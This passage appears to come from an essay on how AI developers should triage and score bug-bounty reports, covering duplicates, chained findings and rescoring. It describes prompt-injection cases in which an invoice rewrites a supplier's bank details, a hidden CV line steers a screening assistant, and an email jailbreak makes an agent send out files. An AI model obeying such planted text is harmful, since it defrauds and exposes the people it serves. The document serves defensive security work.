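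An accounts agent processes invoices without approval, and text in one invoice makes it change the bank details it holds for a supplier. The attack worked in 2 of 50 trials. OpenAI's requirement of 50 per cent would exclude this finding, but it is a security flaw under the model list, with a High impact on integrity and a score of 8.7. At a true success rate of 4 per cent, an attacker would need 74 independent tries for a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The triager should record the success rate beside the score, find out whether anything limits how many invoices a stranger can send, and keep the report open even if ten attempts to reproduce the attack fail.

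tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026) argues against a 50 per cent rule with a bigger number: an agent that makes a million tool calls a day would make 80,000 unauthorised transfers if an injection worked 8 per cent of the time. That figure assumes that all million calls encounter the injection, which is far-fetched. The argument survives without it, because one successful change of bank details can be expensive enough.

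A researcher reports a prompt that makes a model answer cybersecurity questions it normally refuses. The only example is a textbook SQL injection, which would rate CJS-0 by itself. For now, the report should count as a misuse-safeguard failure with the rating pending, and the safeguards team should try the technique on harder tasks. If the technique gives no more help than existing tools on those either, the team can record the report as CJS-0 and send it to feedback.

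Suppose a customer sends a screenshot of a shop's assistant displaying a stranger's name and address. The triager can't classify the finding yet, because the model may have invented both. The shop can find out by looking for the address in its order database and checking the session's tool log. If the assistant retrieved a real order, this is a security flaw, and the shop may have to notify the person whose address was shown. If the tool was never called, it is a content issue.

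A prompt that gets detailed answers about chemical weapons from a general-purpose model exposes a misuse-safeguard failure. If the answers are useful and the prompt is already on a public forum, the report is urgent because anyone can find the prompt. The triager should ask the finder not to send the full answers through the ordinary form, and should have a specialist assess them through a restricted channel.

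Suppose a job applicant hides a line in a CV that leads a screening assistant to recommend them for interview. Microsoft's table would leave this to its separate assessment of content, because nothing has leaked and no tool has acted. Google's 2023 rules would probably have accepted it in a Google product, since they covered injections into tools whose responses help decide something that directly affects victims. The model list also counts it as a qualifying finding, because the applicant has influenced a decision that belongs to the recruiter. With a Low impact on integrity and Passive interaction, it scores 5.3 (Medium), or 6.9 if the assistant screens CVs automatically on arrival.

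### Same root cause or same wording?

For security flaws, two reports should count as duplicates if one repair *outside the model* would stop both. Fifty differently worded emails that all leak data through the same image loader are one finding. The three leaks in Thacker's mail assistant are separate findings because each needs its own repair. If an email also works against another company's assistant, that is a separate flaw for that company to fix.

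Anthropic and other developers can reasonably pay once per root cause, as long as they don't count "the model confuses data with instructions" as a root cause. Every injection shares that cause, so a programme that counted it could pay for the first injection report and close all the others.

Bypasses are harder to compare because the repair is inside the model or its filters. A workable test is to try the later technique after the company repairs the first bypass. If the repair also stops the later technique, the second report is a duplicate; otherwise it is new. The company would have to keep the second report open until then, with a deadline so that finders don't wait indefinitely.

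A developer could misuse this test by installing a filter so broad that it blocks hundreds of unrelated techniques, along with many harmless requests, and then calling all those techniques duplicates. To prevent that, the developer should also check how many harmless requests the filter blocks, and an outside reviewer could examine a sample of the reports the developer closed as duplicates.

When a reworded attack gets past a fix, the original flaw is still there. The company should reopen the original report and pay the second finder for showing that the fix failed, though perhaps less than for a new discovery.

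### Chained findings

Attackers combine flaws, so a company needs to rate the combination as well as its parts. Suppose one finder reports that a mail assistant displays images from any website, which gives an attacker nothing on its own. Another reports that a stranger's email can change the assistant's summary, a flaw that scores 5.3. Together, the two flaws let a stranger read the mailbox, and the combination scores 7.1.

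The company should link the two reports and rate the combined path separately. Whoever demonstrates the combination should receive the difference in reward, even if other people found the individual flaws. Describing what the flaws might lead to isn't enough to earn it. Restricting the images closes the path, but the report about the summary should stay open at 5.3.

Some attack chains combine a guardrail bypass with a security flaw. If a stranger's email contains a jailbreak that overcomes an agent's refusal and gets it to send out the user's files, the security flaw determines the rating and the bypass is part of the method. The safeguards team should still get a copy of the report, because a user might apply the same technique to something worse.

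### When to rate a finding again

Nobody can rescore every finding after each release, so the list should name the changes that matter.

A security flaw's score can rise when the system gains a new source of text, a new tool, wider permissions for an existing tool's account, or a new way for data to leave, or when more people share its memory. For example, letting the read-only mail assistant send email and pay suppliers without approval raises the score of the same injection from 5.3 to 8.6. The person who approves a new tool should therefore have to review the open injection findings first, including any the company decided to tolerate.

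A new model is the main reason to rate a bypass again, so the safeguards team should run its old techniques against each new model before release. The team should also rate a bypass again when somebody publishes the technique or when ordinary tools can do what the bypass allows. An injection flaw also needs retesting on a new model, but a lower success rate isn't a reason to close it if the boundary is still unprotected.

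Each rating should include its date, the model version, the connected tools and, for bypasses, the tools used for comparison. The list should also state whether the company pays a finder more if a later change makes an old finding serious. Either policy is reasonable, but finders will feel cheated if they learn of it only afterwards.
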